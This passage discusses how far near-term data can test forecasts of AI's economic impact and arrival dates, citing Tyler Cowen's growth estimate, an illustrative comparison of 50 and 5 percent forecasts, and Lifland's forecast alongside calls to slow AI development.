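According to New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), the economist Tyler Cowen expects human bottlenecks to limit AI's effect to raising growth from about 2 percent to about 2.5. Growth often changes by more than half a point from one year to the next for other reasons, so three years of data could hardly distinguish his forecast from no effect, though they could distinguish it from growth of 5 percent.

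The forecasts about AI researchers have nearer dates, but a missed date wouldn't refute them. Suppose one person gives a 50 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and another gives 5 percent. Its arrival by then would favour the first person's view by ten to one, but its failure to arrive would favour the second's by only about two to one, because the first person also thought that outcome quite likely.

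Lifland and his colleagues assume in their forecast that there will be no deliberate slowdown, but they are also urging AI companies to pause or substantially slow the most advanced development. If the companies do so, the forecast's dates will go untested.
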